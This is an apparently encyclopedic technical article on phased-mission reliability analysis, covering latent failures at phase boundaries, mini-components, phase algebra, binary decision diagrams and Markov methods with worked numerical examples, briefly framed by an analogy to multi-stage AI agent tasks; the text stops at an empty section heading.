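# Phased-mission reliability analysis and multi-stage AI agent tasks

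## What is a phased mission, and why can phase reliabilities not simply be multiplied?

Phased-mission analysis is a set of methods for calculating the probability that a system completes a mission whose demands change as it proceeds. Engineers developed them for spacecraft, weapons and reactor safety systems, where a part that fails early usually stays failed, and the failure may not matter until much later.

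The usual example of a phased mission is an aircraft flight. *Phased mission modelling using fault tree analysis* (La Band and Andrews, 2004) divides a flight into taxiing out, take-off, climb, cruise, descent, landing and taxiing back. The aircraft is the same throughout, but the parts that must work change from phase to phase. The landing gear, for example, must work on the runway and again at touchdown, but isn't needed during the cruise. The stresses on the parts also change (Xing and Amari, *Reliability of Phased-mission Systems*), so a part may be more likely to fail in one phase than in another.

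An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and reading their results. Its work also falls into stages. In planning, it decides what to do; in tool acquisition, it finds or gains access to the tools the plan requires; and in execution, it carries out the plan. A mistake in the plan may do no harm until execution, much as a jammed landing gear does no harm until the descent. This similarity is the reason to ask whether the aerospace mathematics also fits agents.

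### Phases, components and success criteria

A phased mission is a mission of successive phases performed by one set of components. A component is any part that can work or fail and whose state passes from phase to phase. A phase is a period in which the configuration of the system and its success criterion stay the same, and the success criterion is the rule that says which combinations of working components are enough. Mission reliability is the probability that the system meets the criterion in every phase. (A stage of an agent's task is not yet a phase in this sense. It becomes one when somebody puts it in a model and gives it components and a criterion.)

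Esary and Ziehms (1975), in *Reliability Analysis of Phased Missions*, explained the idea with a fire at a small chemical factory. The fire department has a multipurpose engine, a tanker and a light truck. The factory has sprinklers, a hydrant and a special apparatus for chemical fires. To evacuate the building, the crew needs either the multipurpose engine or the light truck plus working sprinklers. To contain the fire, it needs the special apparatus, help from the engine or the light truck, and water from the hydrant or, failing that, from the tanker through the engine's pumps. Either the apparatus or the engine can then bring the fire under control, again with water from either source.

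Esary and Ziehms assume that components fail independently of one another, that each is either working or failed, and that nobody repairs or replaces them. Each component therefore starts a phase in the same state in which it ended the previous one. This carry-over makes the phases depend on each other even though the components do not. Suppose the chemical apparatus breaks while people are still leaving the factory. The evacuation succeeds, but the attempt to contain the fire fails as soon as it starts. The breakage is a latent failure, which is a failure that has already happened but does no visible harm until a later phase needs the part.

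Two more tools, fault trees and minimal cut sets, come from general reliability engineering. A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine to make the system fail. The analyst puts the system failure, called the top event, at the top and works down through the possible causes of each event until every branch ends in the failure of a single component. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur to cause the event above, and an OR gate means that one is enough. The analyst then uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets. *Systems Reliability for Phased Missions* (La Band, 2005) defines these as the smallest combinations of component failures that cause the top event. The evacuation phase of the factory fire has two minimal cut sets: engine and light truck, or engine and sprinklers. The containment phase has four, one of which is the special apparatus alone.

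The failure rate, or hazard rate, is the chance that a component fails in the next unit of time, given that it has survived so far. For much hardware, this rate starts high as weak units fail, stays roughly flat for a while, then rises with wear, a pattern called the bathtub curve. Reliability calculations typically assume the flat part, with a constant failure rate λ. Under this assumption, the probability of surviving a phase of length T is e^(−λT), and a component that still works is as good as a new one.

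### Two units, two phases

An invented example with easy numbers shows what carry-over does to the arithmetic. Take two identical, independent units. Each has a 0.9 chance of surviving phase 1 and, if it does, a 0.9 chance of surviving phase 2. Phase 1 needs at least one working unit and phase 2 needs both. (Esary and Ziehms treat the same mission in symbols.)

Phase 2 can succeed only if both units are still working at its end, and no unit recovers from failure. The mission therefore succeeds only if both units survive both phases:

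0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561

Phase 1 fails only if both units fail, which has probability 0.01, so its reliability is 0.99. Phase 2, starting with two working units, has reliability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Multiplying the two gives 0.802, far above the correct figure. Each factor is correct for a phase taken alone, but the 0.81 applies only if both units are working when phase 2 starts, and phase 1 can succeed with only one left. As Esary and Ziehms stress, allowing for the age of the units does not correct the error. The 0.9 for phase 2 already describes a unit that has been through phase 1.

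An analyst who notices the mistake might replace the 0.81 with 0.6561, the probability that the system meets the phase 2 criterion, counted from the start of the mission. Multiplying this by 0.99 gives 0.650, which is too low. Success in phase 2 already implies success in phase 1, so the extra factor counts the risk of phase 1 twice.

Esary and Ziehms prove that both errors are general for missions whose components are independent and cannot be repaired, and whose phases can each be described with AND and OR gates. The product is never too low if each phase's reliability is calculated as though every component works when the phase starts, and never too high if the calculation counts component failures from the start of the mission. Their proof of the second result, which makes the product a lower bound, uses the fact that the phases share components, so whatever keeps the system working in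 one phase tends to help it in the others.

Multiplying gives the exact mission reliability if the second factor is the probability of success in phase 2 given success in phase 1. Here that factor is 0.6627, and 0.99 × 0.6627 = 0.6561. But to find that factor, we need to know how often a successful phase 1 ends with two working units and how often with one, so multiplying doesn't avoid the work of tracking the components from one phase to the next.

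The order of the phases also matters. If phase 1 needs both units and phase 2 needs only one, every mission that reaches phase 2 starts it with both units working, so multiplying the phase reliabilities gives the correct answer, 0.81 × 0.99 = 0.802. The mission fails about 20% of the time in this order, compared with 34% when the phase that needs only one unit comes first.

Multiplying phase reliabilities can give the wrong answer even when the success criterion stays the same. Esary (1977), in *The Effect of Modeling Depth on Reliability Prediction for Systems*, imagines a device that must complete two identical, brief cycles of operation. It completes a single cycle 99% of the time, so multiplying predicts a reliability of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 for two. But the device contains two parallel components, each with a 0.9 chance of surviving a cycle, and needs only one of them to work. Each component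 survives both cycles with probability 0.81, so the chance that at least one does is 0.9639. The product is too high because the device can complete its first cycle with only one component still working, which leaves it no backup for the second. Esary shows that, apart from unusual special cases, the product is right only for a series system, where every component must work, and then only if each component that survives a phase is as likely as a new one to survive the next.

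### Latent failure at a phase boundary

The two-unit mission fails with probability 1 − 0.6561 = 0.3439. Sorting the missions by how many units still work at the end of phase 1 shows when the failures occur.

| Units working at the end of phase 1 | Probability | What happens | Share of mission failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | The mission fails during phase 1 | 0.01 |
| One | 0.18 | The mission fails at the instant phase 2 begins | 0.18 |
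| Both | 0.81 | At least one unit fails during phase 2, with probability 0.19 | 0.1539 |

More than half of the failure probability, 0.18, falls at the change from phase 1 to phase 2, when no unit breaks. One unit had already broken in phase 1, which could succeed without it, and the mission failed when the success criterion changed. A phase-by-phase analysis that assumes two working units at the start of phase 2 omits this 0.18. It gives a mission failure probability of only 0.198, made up of 0.01 in phase 1 and 0.188 in phase 2. The phase 2 figure is slightly above the true 0.1539 because the analysis includes missions that have already ended. Sturdier units in phase 2 would reduce the 0.1539 but not the 0.18.

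Ma and Trivedi (1999), in *An algorithm for reliability analysis of phased-mission systems*, calculated such a jump for a system of three components, A, B and C, each with a failure rate of 0.0001 per hour. In the first phase, which lasts ten hours, the system fails if A fails or if B and C both fail. In the next phase, it fails if any of the three has failed. At the moment the phase changes, the probability that the mission has failed jumps from 0.0010 to 0.0030. There is no jump when the system then moves to a phase that needs only one working component, because component failures that the system survived under a stricter criterion cannot fail it under a looser one. They also ran the three phases in all six possible orders. A low probability of failure in the early phases did not predict a low probability later, and only the order from strictest to loosest had no jumps.

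Somani and Trivedi (1993), in *Phased-Mission System Analysis Using Boolean Algebraic Methods*, sort combinations of component failures into four cases at each change of phase. A combination may be harmless in both phases, fatal in both, harmless before the change and fatal after it (a latent failure), or fatal before and harmless after. In the last case, the system seems to recover if it is judged only by the state of its equipment. In the factory fire, losing both the engine and the sprinklers during the evacuation makes that phase fail, yet the special apparatus, the light truck and the hydrant could still contain the fire. Esary and Ziehms rule out such apparent recoveries by ending the mission at the first system failure, whatever the equipment could do afterwards.

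A cruder analysis is sometimes good enough. Somani and Trivedi remark that counting a landing-gear failure as fatal even during the cruise changes the overall result very little and requires less computation. But making such pessimistic assumptions throughout an analysis leads to an over-designed system. It also obscures the timing of the failure. La Band and Andrews argue for calculating the failure probability of each phase separately because the consequences can differ so much between phases.

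### Origins in spaceflight and weapons

Later authors often treat the 1975 paper by Esary and Ziehms as the start of the subject, but Esary and Ziehms credited earlier work by Rubin (1964) and by Weisberg and Schmidt (1966). Esary recalls that this work grew out of crewed spaceflight, where planners had to predict both mission success and crew safety, and that it gave conservative approximations. Esary and Ziehms contributed an exact method, which turns any phased mission into an equivalent single-phase system.

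Two offices of the US Navy supported their research, and much of the early work dealt with weapons. A weapon may wait for a long and unknown time before it is used. Bell (1975), in *Multi-phase-mission reliability of maintained systems*, therefore allowed for a phase of "operational readiness", in which crews can still repair what breaks, before the active mission. Pilnick (1977), in *An example of phased mission reliability analysis*, worked through a hypothetical naval weapons system mostly with diagrams, to spare readers the mathematics.

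In the same year, Burdick, Fussell and colleagues (1977) applied the method to nuclear safety in *Phased Mission Analysis*. They compared exact and approximate calculations for the emergency core cooling system of a boiling water reactor and found good agreement. Ma and Trivedi later found mistakes in the printed cut sets for one phase, but their own exact result under the same assumptions, a failure probability of about 0.00052, was almost identical. Some of the approximations that Burdick and colleagues reviewed are bounds that avoid the full calculation. The simplest adds the failure probabilities of the phases, each calculated from the start of the mission. For the two units, that gives 0.01 + 0.3439 = 0.3539, which is conservative because it is slightly higher than the true failure probability of 0.3439.

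Bounds are attractive because exact models grow quickly. *Advancing Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Critical Systems Using Python and Time Simulations* (Paulos, Tirone and colleagues, 2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, models a thruster that draws its propellant through four valves. The model has 6 minimal cut sets for one phase, each a pair of valve failures, and 24 for two phases, because each failure in a pair can occur in either phase. Paulos and colleagues also doubt that a constant failure rate suits long missions. For one three-year case, the standard calculation gave a failure probability of 0.28, while their simulation, which assumed that early failures are rare, gave about 0.0001. The two results rest on different assumptions about lifetimes, and neither was tested against thrusters that have flown.

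## How is mission reliability calculated when nothing is repaired?

Without repair, a component can have only four histories in a three-phase mission: it fails in phase 1, 2 or 3, or not at all. The exact methods all use this fact, starting with the one Esary and Ziehms published in 1975. Engineers call these methods combinatorial because they work with combinations of failed components and don't track the system from moment to moment.

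### Mini-components

Esary and Ziehms replace each component with imaginary parts in series, one for each phase so far. In phase j, component A becomes a₁, a₂, …, aⱼ, and it works only if all of them work. Later authors call these parts mini-components. The parts fail independently, and the failure probability of aⱼ, written qⱼ, is the probability that A fails during phase j given that it survived the earlier phases.

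The chain's parts can be treated as independent, even though a real component that breaks in phase 1 can't survive phase 2. The parts are in series, so once a₁ has failed, A counts as failed even if a₂ works. Esary and Ziehms prove that the chain gives each possible history of A the correct probability. For example, the probability of surviving two phases and failing in the third is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)q₃ for both the chain and the real component. Because the real components fail independently of one another, correct probabilities for each component's history are enough to make the whole system's probabilities correct.

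The probability that A has failed by the end of phase j is

Fⱼ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qⱼ)

At time t after the start of phase j (for j greater than 1), Xing and Amari split the probability in two:

Fⱼ(t) = [1 − (1 − q₁)…(1 − qⱼ₋₁)] + (1 − q₁)…(1 − qⱼ₋₁) × qⱼ(t)

The part in square brackets is the probability that A had already failed when phase j began, which is how the calculation includes latent failures. The rest is the probability that A survived until then and failed within time t. Somani and Trivedi call the bracketed part a "mass at the origin" because the clock restarts with each phase and this probability is already present at time zero.

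If A has a constant failure rate λᵢ during phase i, which lasts Tᵢ, then 1 − qᵢ = e^(−λᵢTᵢ). The rate may differ between phases. If it also changes as A ages, Somani and Trivedi measure time from the start of the mission rather than from the start of each phase.

The analyst puts the mini-components into each phase's fault tree, then joins the trees under one OR gate, because failure in any phase fails the mission. The result is a single-phase system that standard software can solve. The software must solve the joined tree as a whole, because the mini-component a₁ appears in every phase that uses A. The phase trees therefore still depend on each other, and multiplying the phase reliabilities would be wrong.

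The drawback is that a system of n components and m phases can need as many as n × m mini-components. The factory fire, with six components and three phases, needs 15 rather than 18 because the later phases don't use the sprinklers and the last doesn't use the light truck. Somani and Trivedi point out that finding the cut sets of such a large tree takes a lot of computation, and that approximate solutions may contain large errors because so many events appear more than once.

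### The same three phases in two orders

A standard example is the three-component system that Ma and Trivedi ran in all six phase orders. The loose phase needs at least one of components A, B and C, the middle phase needs A and at least one of B and C, and the strict phase needs all three. To keep the arithmetic easy, we assume an invented 0.95 chance that each component survives each phase, given that it survived the one before.

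If the order is loose, middle, strict, the mission succeeds only if all three components are still working at the end. This requires all nine mini-components to work, so the mission reliability is 0.95⁹ = 0.630.

The reverse order takes more work. All three components survive the strict phase with probability 0.95³ = 0.8574. In the middle phase, all three survive again with probability 0.8574, or A survives with just one of the others, with probability 2 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.0903. The loose phase then fails only if every remaining component fails, so it succeeds with probability 0.9999 from three components and 0.9975 from two. The mission reliability is

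0.8574 × (0.8574 × 0.9999 + 0.0903 × 0.9975) = 0.812

| | Loose, middle, strict | Strict, middle, loose |
|---|---|---|
| Mission fails in phase 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1426 |
| Mission fails in phase 2 | 0.1060 | 0.0449 |
| Mission fails in phase 3 | 0.2637 | 0.0003 |
| Mission reliability | 0.6302 | 0.8122 |
| Product of phase reliabilities, with new components in each phase | 0.8124 | 0.8124 |

The shortcut in the last row gives the same answer for both orders, because the order of the factors doesn't affect their product. That answer is off by only 0.0002 when the strict phase comes first, but when the loose phase comes first, it predicts that 19% of missions will fail, when the true figure is 37%. Testing the shortcut only on the strict-first mission would not reveal this error. The conservative product, which counts component failures from the start of the mission, underestimates reliability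 in both orders, giving 0.563 with the loose phase first and 0.764 with the strict phase first.

Cut cancellation explains why the loose-first mission was so easy to calculate. The technique comes from the work of Rubin and of Weisberg and Schmidt in the 1960s, and Esary and Ziehms used mini-components to justify it. The analyst can delete a minimal cut set from a phase if that set contains a minimal cut set of a later phase. For example, the loose phase fails if A, B and C have all failed. But A's failure alone fails the middle phase, so the mission would fail anyway, and the analyst can delete the cut set from the loose phase. The analyst can also delete both cut sets of the middle phase, because each contains a cut set of the strict phase that follows, and this leaves only the strict phase to calculate.

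The rule doesn't work in the other direction, because a component failure that would have been fatal in phase 1 may not happen until phase 2, when the system can tolerate it. With the strict phase first, the analyst can therefore delete only one cut set, the failure of A in the strict phase, which would also cause the middle phase to fail. Cancellation leaves the mission reliability unchanged but loses information about timing. After cancellation, the loose-first mission appears to fail only in its last phase, although 0.106 of its failure probability comes from phase 2.

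### Phase algebra

Mini-components deal with carry-over by adding parts. Several researchers, including Somani and Trivedi, chose instead to keep one variable for each component in each phase and to write rules for combining them. Let Aᵢ mean that A works until the end of phase i, and ¬Aᵢ that it has failed by then. Where phase i comes before phase j, the rules are:

| Combination | Reduces to | Reason |
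|---|---|---|
| Aᵢ and Aⱼ | Aⱼ | A component that works until the end of phase j also worked in phase i |
| ¬Aᵢ and ¬Aⱼ | ¬Aᵢ | A component that has failed by the end of phase i stays failed |
| ¬Aᵢ and Aⱼ | Impossible | A failed component can't work again |
| Aᵢ or Aⱼ | Aᵢ | Working until the end of phase j already implies Aᵢ |
| ¬Aᵢ or ¬Aⱼ | ¬Aⱼ | Failure by the end of phase i already implies ¬Aⱼ |
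| Aᵢ or ¬Aⱼ | Certain | A component that doesn't work until the end of phase i has also failed by the end of phase j |

Xing and Amari prove the rules from the series relation, which makes Aᵢ the same as "a₁ and a₂ and … and aᵢ". To prove that "Aᵢ and Aⱼ" reduces to Aⱼ, write out both chains:

(a₁ and … and aᵢ) and (a₁ and … and aⱼ)

Every part of the shorter chain also appears in the longer one, and requiring the same part twice adds nothing, so the combination reduces to a₁ and … and aⱼ, which is Aⱼ.

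The proof that "¬Aᵢ and Aⱼ" is impossible is just as short. A has failed by the end of phase i if at least one of a₁ to aᵢ has failed, so the combination is

(not a₁ or … or not aᵢ) and (a₁ and … and aⱼ)

The first bracket requires at least one of the first i parts to have failed, and the second requires all of those parts to work, so no outcome can satisfy both. The rules in the lower half of the table follow from swapping "working" with "failed" and "and" with "or".

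The combination "Aᵢ and ¬Aⱼ", which means that A survives phase i but fails by the end of phase j, can't be reduced. Its probability is the chance that A survives to the end of phase i times the chance that it then fails by the end of phase j. In the three-component example, A survives phase 1 but fails by the end of phase 3 with probability 0.95 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.0926. The complement, "¬Aᵢ or Aⱼ", can't be reduced either. Xing and Amari write that it has no physical meaning without repair, but Ma and Trivedi give it a valid meaning, that A either fails by the end of phase i or survives to the end of phase j. Its probability here is 0.05 + 0.8574 = 0.9074, which is 1 minus 0.0926.

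Somani and Trivedi use the algebra to split mission failure into non-overlapping pieces whose probabilities can be added. They start with the failure combinations of the last phase, then add the combinations that fail each earlier phase but none of the phases after it. When the strict phase comes first in the example, the pieces are 0.0029 for the loose phase, 0.1037 for the middle phase and 0.0812 for the strict phase. Their sum, 0.1878, is the correct probability of mission failure. But the pieces don't show when missions fail. If A breaks during the strict phase, the mission ends there, yet the failure is counted under a later phase because the middle phase also needs A.

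Ma and Trivedi instead work forward from the first phase. They cancel redundant cut sets at the start and make the failure combinations within each phase non-overlapping early on, which greatly reduces the number of intermediate terms.

### Binary decision diagrams

Zang, Sun and Trivedi (1999) combined phase algebra with binary decision diagrams in *A BDD-based algorithm for reliability analysis of phased-mission systems*. A binary decision diagram is a graph that encodes a logical formula so that a computer can calculate the exact probability that the formula is true. According to Reed, Dunnett and Andrews, in *High Performance Reliability Analysis of Phased Mission Systems*, this was the first use of such diagrams for phased missions, and it allowed analysis of missions too large for the earlier fault-tree methods.

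The diagram starts from a single node. Each node is a yes-or-no question, such as whether A has failed by the end of phase 3, and has a 1-edge for yes and a 0-edge for no. The edges lead to more nodes and finally to an end point marked 1 for mission failure or 0 for success. Each set of answers follows exactly one path, so the paths are mutually exclusive, and the probability of mission failure is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that end in 1. To keep the diagram small, the software merges identical parts and removes any node whose two edges lead to the same place.

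The software first turns each phase's fault tree into a diagram, working up through its gates, and then joins the phase diagrams with OR. Joining is routine when the top nodes of two diagrams belong to different components. When they belong to the same component, it needs phase algebra. Suppose diagram G starts by asking whether A has failed by the end of phase i, and diagram H whether A has failed by the end of the later phase j. In backward ordering, which puts later phases above earlier ones, the joined diagram asks about phase j first:

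- If A has not failed by the end of phase j, it had not failed by the end of phase i either. The software follows the 0-edges of both G and H, and the question about phase i drops out.
- If A has failed by the end of phase j, it may have failed before or after the end of phase i. The software follows the 1-edge of H and keeps the whole of G.

As a result, only a 1-edge can join two questions about the same component. Xing and Amari prefer backward ordering because it leaves fewer dependencies to handle when the software calculates the probability, and because common components cancel while the diagram is being built. This advantage depends on the algorithm, though. Reed and colleagues later developed a method that performs the same with the phases in either direction.

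The strict-first mission shows how the calculation works. The diagram starts by asking whether A has failed by the end of phase 3 and, if so, whether it had already failed by the end of phase 2. This gives three cases:

| What happens to A | Probability | Probability of mission failure in this case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives the mission | 0.8574 | 0.0998 | 0.0855 |
| Fails by the end of phase 2 | 0.0975 | 1 | 0.0975 |
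| Fails in phase 3 | 0.0451 | 0.1061 | 0.0048 |

The contributions again add up to 0.1878. The probabilities 0.0998 and 0.1061 come from the parts of the diagram for B and C. They differ because losing both B and C in phase 3 matters only if A is lost too.

An ordinary diagram program would get the last row wrong because it multiplies the probabilities along a path as if the events were independent. It would multiply the chance that A has failed by the end of phase 3 (0.1426) by the chance that it survived phase 2 (0.9025) and get 0.1287. The correct probability is 0.1426 − 0.0975 = 0.0451, where 0.0975 is the chance that A has failed by the end of phase 2.

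The evaluation rule makes this correction automatically. Let D be the diagram below some node, p the probability that the answer at that node is yes, and D₁ and D₀ the diagrams at the ends of its 1-edge and 0-edge. If the 1-edge leads to a different component, the ordinary rule applies:

P(D) = P(D₁) + (1 − p) × [P(D₀) − P(D₁)]

If the 1-edge leads to an earlier phase of the same component, the rule becomes

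P(D) = P(D₁) + (1 − p) × [P(D₀) − P(D₁₀)]

where D₁₀ is the diagram reached by following the 1-edge and then a 0-edge. For the node about A in phase 3, this gives 0.1932 + 0.8574 × (0.0998 − 0.1061) = 0.1878. The software applies these rules from the bottom of the diagram to the top.

Zang and colleagues found in their own experiments that this method used less computing time and storage than one based on non-overlapping sums. Its speed depends heavily on the order of the components in the diagram, and no known procedure finds the best order for every fault tree. Xing and Amari add that the method gives correct results only if every phase uses the same component order and all the variables of a component stay together. *Comments on PMS BDD Generation* (Xing and Dugan, 2004) discussed difficulties with the algorithm, and Xing and Dugan later removed these restrictions by adding a step that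 allows any order.

In *Using Reliability Analysis to Support Decision Making in Phased Mission Systems*, Zhang and Prescott corrected an error introduced by a later version of the method, which handles components that can fail in more than one way, such as a valve that sticks open or shut. In a small test case, an unnecessary node made the software count some phase 1 failures twice. Zhang and Prescott also want the diagrams to be fast enough for a drone that must choose a new mission after a fault, so they fix the order of the variables before take-off. They base the order on the fault trees of every task the drone can perform, so that the variables don't need reordering in flight.

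Diagrams can still become too large. *Flexible truncation method for the reliability assessment of phased mission systems* (Lu, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2016) warns that the number of nodes or paths can grow very rapidly when a mission has many phases. For systems with many similar components, *Reliability analysis of general phased mission systems with a new survival signature* (Huang, Aslett and Coolen, 2018) proposes counting how many components of each type survive, without recording which ones. In the strict-first mission, suppose that exactly two of the three components survive phase 2. Two of the three equally likely pairs include A, so the middle phase succeeds with probability 2/3. The chance of exactly two survivors is 0.1354, and 2/3 of that is 0.0903, the same figure as before. Counting saves more work as the number of identical components grows.

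### What the calculation assumes

All these methods assume that components fail independently within a phase, which rules out events such as a lightning strike that destroys several at once. They also assume that the phases follow a fixed sequence and that no component is repaired during the mission. Repair would make "¬Aᵢ and Aⱼ" possible, and the simplifications that rely on its being impossible would fail. Most of the methods take the length of each phase as known and fixed, though Somani and Trivedi also allow for random durations.

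The system must also be coherent, meaning that a further component failure never improves it. Xing and Amari describe a non-coherent system as one that can go from failed to working when a component fails, or from working to failed when a component is repaired. Finally, whether the system works must depend only on which components have failed, not on the order in which they failed. This excludes, for example, many systems with spares that switch on when another unit breaks.

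An analyst must also decide whether a component can fail during a phase that doesn't use it. Ma and Trivedi assume by default that an idle component cannot fail, while KITT-1, an earlier program, gives it the same failure rate as an active one. With the invented survival probability of 0.95 per phase, a component that is idle in phase 2 survives the three-phase mission with probability 0.9025 under Ma and Trivedi's assumption and 0.857 under KITT-1's. Huang and colleagues note that for ageing components the choice also affects which ones count as identical, since a component that was idle in phase 1 may have less wear than one that was in use.

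### Missions that can lose a phase

So far, failure in any phase has meant failure of the mission, but some missions can succeed even if a phase fails. A probe that collects data in three periods, for example, may still be useful if it misses one. *Reliability analysis of phased-mission systems with combinatorial phase requirements* (Xing and Dugan, 2001) covers such missions. A combinatorial phase requirement is a rule that says which combinations of phase failures make the mission fail. The mission might fail only when every phase fails, for example, or when at least two out of three do. The software builds the phase diagrams as before but joins them according to this rule, still using phase algebra for components that appear in several phases.

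If the three-component mission needs only two of its three phases to succeed and continues after a failed phase, its reliability rises from 0.630 to 0.894 with the loose phase first, and from 0.812 to 0.938 with the strict phase first. Cut cancellation can now give the wrong answer. With the loose phase first, it would delete every cut set of the loose and middle phases, so both would appear certain to succeed and the calculated mission reliability would be 1 instead of 0.894.

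A mission can also have more than two outcomes. Xing and Amari describe a space system, loosely based on one at NASA, that gathers data in phases of 33, 100 and 67 hours. It has eight components of four types, and the requirements change from phase to phase. For example, it needs both components of type C in phase 1, neither in phase 2, and at least one in phase 3. The result is excellent if all three phases succeed, good if phase 3 and at least one other phase succeed, acceptable if only one phase succeeds, and a failure if none does.

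Allowing for a small chance that the system fails to contain a fault, the calculated probability is 0.9859 for an excellent result and 0.9996 for one that is at least good. A result that is good but not excellent has probability 0.0137, an acceptable result 0.00013, and failure 0.00027. Under the usual requirement that every phase must succeed, about 1.4% of these missions would count as failures, although nearly all of them still return good data.

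## How are repair, uncertain durations and changes of route handled?

The combinatorial methods require that failed components stay failed and that every mission go through the same phases in the same order. When a crew can repair components, or the next phase depends on which components have failed, analysts usually use state-based methods, which track the probability of each combination of working and failed components through the mission. These methods also suit systems in which the order of failures matters.

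The basic tool is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of moving to another state depends only on the present state. In a phased mission, a state is normally a list of which components work. The analyst calculates how each state's probability changes during one phase, then converts the final probabilities into starting probabilities for the next.

### Crossing a phase boundary

In the two-unit mission, phase 1 needs one unit, phase 2 needs both, and each unit has a 0.9 chance of surviving each phase. Three states are enough to describe the mission: both units work, one works, or the mission has failed. A vector lists the probabilities of these states at any moment, in that order, and starts as (1, 0, 0).

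The analyst multiplies this vector by a matrix for phase 1 (P₁), a matrix for the boundary (B), and a matrix for phase 2 (P₂). Each row gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the three states.

| From | P₁ | B without repair | B with repair | P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.81, 0, 0.19 |
| One works | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 |
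| Mission failed | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Phase 1 ends with the vector (0.81, 0.18, 0.01). Without repair, the boundary matrix moves all of the 0.18 to mission failure. The vector becomes (0.81, 0, 0.19), and mission reliability after phase 2 is 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.656, as before.

Suppose that a crew has a 0.5 chance of repairing a single failed unit between the phases (another invented figure). Half of the 0.18 probability of having one failed unit returns to the state with both units working, so phase 2 starts from (0.90, 0, 0.10). Mission reliability rises to 0.90 × 0.81 = 0.729. Repair can't save the 1% of missions that lose both units in phase 1, because those missions have already failed.

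For m phases, the final vector is

π₀ × P₁ × B₁ × P₂ × B₂ × … × Pₘ

where π₀ is the starting vector. Mission reliability is the sum of the final probabilities of the states that meet the last criterion. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues, in *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Multiple Phased Systems using DEEM*, use the same alternation of phase and boundary matrices. If failure and repair rates are constant within a phase of length T, the phase matrix is e^(QT), where Q is the matrix of those rates. La Band also allows for phases that need a function only at a single instant. No component can change state during such a phase, so it adds a boundary matrix but no phase matrix.

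Reed and colleagues work through a case in which repair continues during the phases. Two components, D and F, can each fail in two ways, each at a rate of 0.001 per hour, and are repaired at a rate of 0.01 per hour. Each component is either working or failed in one of the two ways, so the pair has nine possible states. In the part of the mission they analyse, phase 1 does not require D or F, but phase 2 fails if either has failed in the first way. After the 100 hours of phase 1, five of the nine states meet this failure condition, and their probabilities add up to 0.1131, which is the probability of failure at the boundary between the phases. After another 100 hours, the total probability of failure is 0.2628.

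With the same failure rates and no repair, the two figures would be 0.173 and 0.303. But among missions that get past the boundary, a slightly higher share fails during phase 2 with repair (16.9%) than without it (15.7%), because a component that has failed in the second, harmless way can't fail in the first way until someone repairs it.

### One chain or several

Xing and Amari compare the main Markov methods on the three-component mission with the loose phase first. The loose phase needs at least one of A, B and C, so it has seven acceptable combinations of working components and one failure state, for a total of eight states. The middle phase needs A and at least one of B and C, so it has three acceptable combinations and one failure state. The strict phase has one acceptable combination and one failure state.

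*A non-homogeneous Markov model for phased-mission reliability analysis* (Smotherman and Zemoudeh, 1989) represents the whole mission as a single Markov chain. In the textbook case, the chain has 12 states, made up of 11 acceptable states (7 + 3 + 1 across the phases) and a shared failure state. Phase changes are ordinary transitions with their own rates. All the rates may vary with time (hence "non-homogeneous"), so the chain can represent wear and phases of random length. The disadvantage is the chain's size, since it contains the states of every phase.

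Somani and colleagues instead solve a separate chain for each phase, with 8, 4 and 2 states, and map the state probabilities from each phase to the next. The largest matrix then has 64 entries rather than 144. According to Xing and Amari, this greatly reduces computing time on large systems without losing accuracy.

Dugan's method uses a single chain containing every state that any phase needs. The software solves the chain once per phase, using that phase's rates, and the final probabilities become the starting probabilities for the next phase. Xing and Amari point out that this can cause an error, because a state that the method has classed as a system failure can't become acceptable in a later phase.

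This matters when a strict phase comes before a loose one. In the strict-first mission, losing A is fatal in the first two phases but acceptable in the third if B or C still works. A mission can therefore reach phase 3 with all three components working, lose A there and still succeed, but Dugan's chain would count it as a failure.

Xing and Amari list four states that the chain wrongly treats as failures in the third phase: the three with a single working component, and the one with only B and C working. With the invented 0.95 chance of surviving each phase, this error lowers the calculated mission reliability from 0.812 to 0.766. If the rule also excludes the states where only B or only C has failed, which count as failures in the strict phase but not in the middle one, the mission needs all three components throughout and the calculated reliability is 0.630.

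Separate chains avoid the error because each phase has its own list of failure states. The state with only B and C working has probability zero at the start of phase 3, since no surviving mission can be in it then, but the system can enter it during the phase.

### Too many states

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem engineers call state explosion. If each component either works or has failed, ten components have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million. To get the general count, Reed and colleagues add one to each component's number of failure modes and multiply the results. Twenty components with two failure modes each have about 3.5 billion combinations. Leaving out the states in which a phase fails reduces the number, but often not by enough.

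In the traditional approach, a single phase that depends on the order of failures forces the analyst to use a Markov chain for the whole mission. The phase-modular method, which Meshkat, Xing and colleagues (2003), in *An overview of the phase-modular fault tree approach to phased mission system*, describe for space missions, uses Markov chains only for the parts that need them. Xing and Amari illustrate it with eight components, A to H, and three phases:

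1. The analyst divides each phase's fault tree into modules that share no components. Phase 2, for example, has the modules {A, B, F} and {C, E}.
2. Modules from different phases that have a component in common go into the same group. This leaves two groups for the whole mission, {A, B, F, G} and {C, D, E, H}.
3. The first group contains only ordinary gates such as AND and OR, so a binary decision diagram can solve it. The second depends on the order of failures in phases 2 and 3, so it needs a Markov chain.
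4. A final decision diagram combines the results for the two groups and gives the exact mission reliability.

A Markov chain for all eight components would have about 256 states, but the chain for the second group has at most 16. The calculation still includes carry-over because the analyst solves each group across all its phases. But this reduction depends on how the system divides into groups. If a single phase tied A to C, the two groups would merge and the chain would again have about 256 states.

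Reed and colleagues put the non-repairable components at the top of a decision diagram and use Markov chains only for the repairable ones further down. Their example has six components with two failure modes each. A single Markov chain for all six would have 729 states, but the largest chain they use covers only three components and has 27 states. The result is approximate because the diagram records the phase in which a non-repairable component fails but not the exact time.

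### Phases of uncertain length

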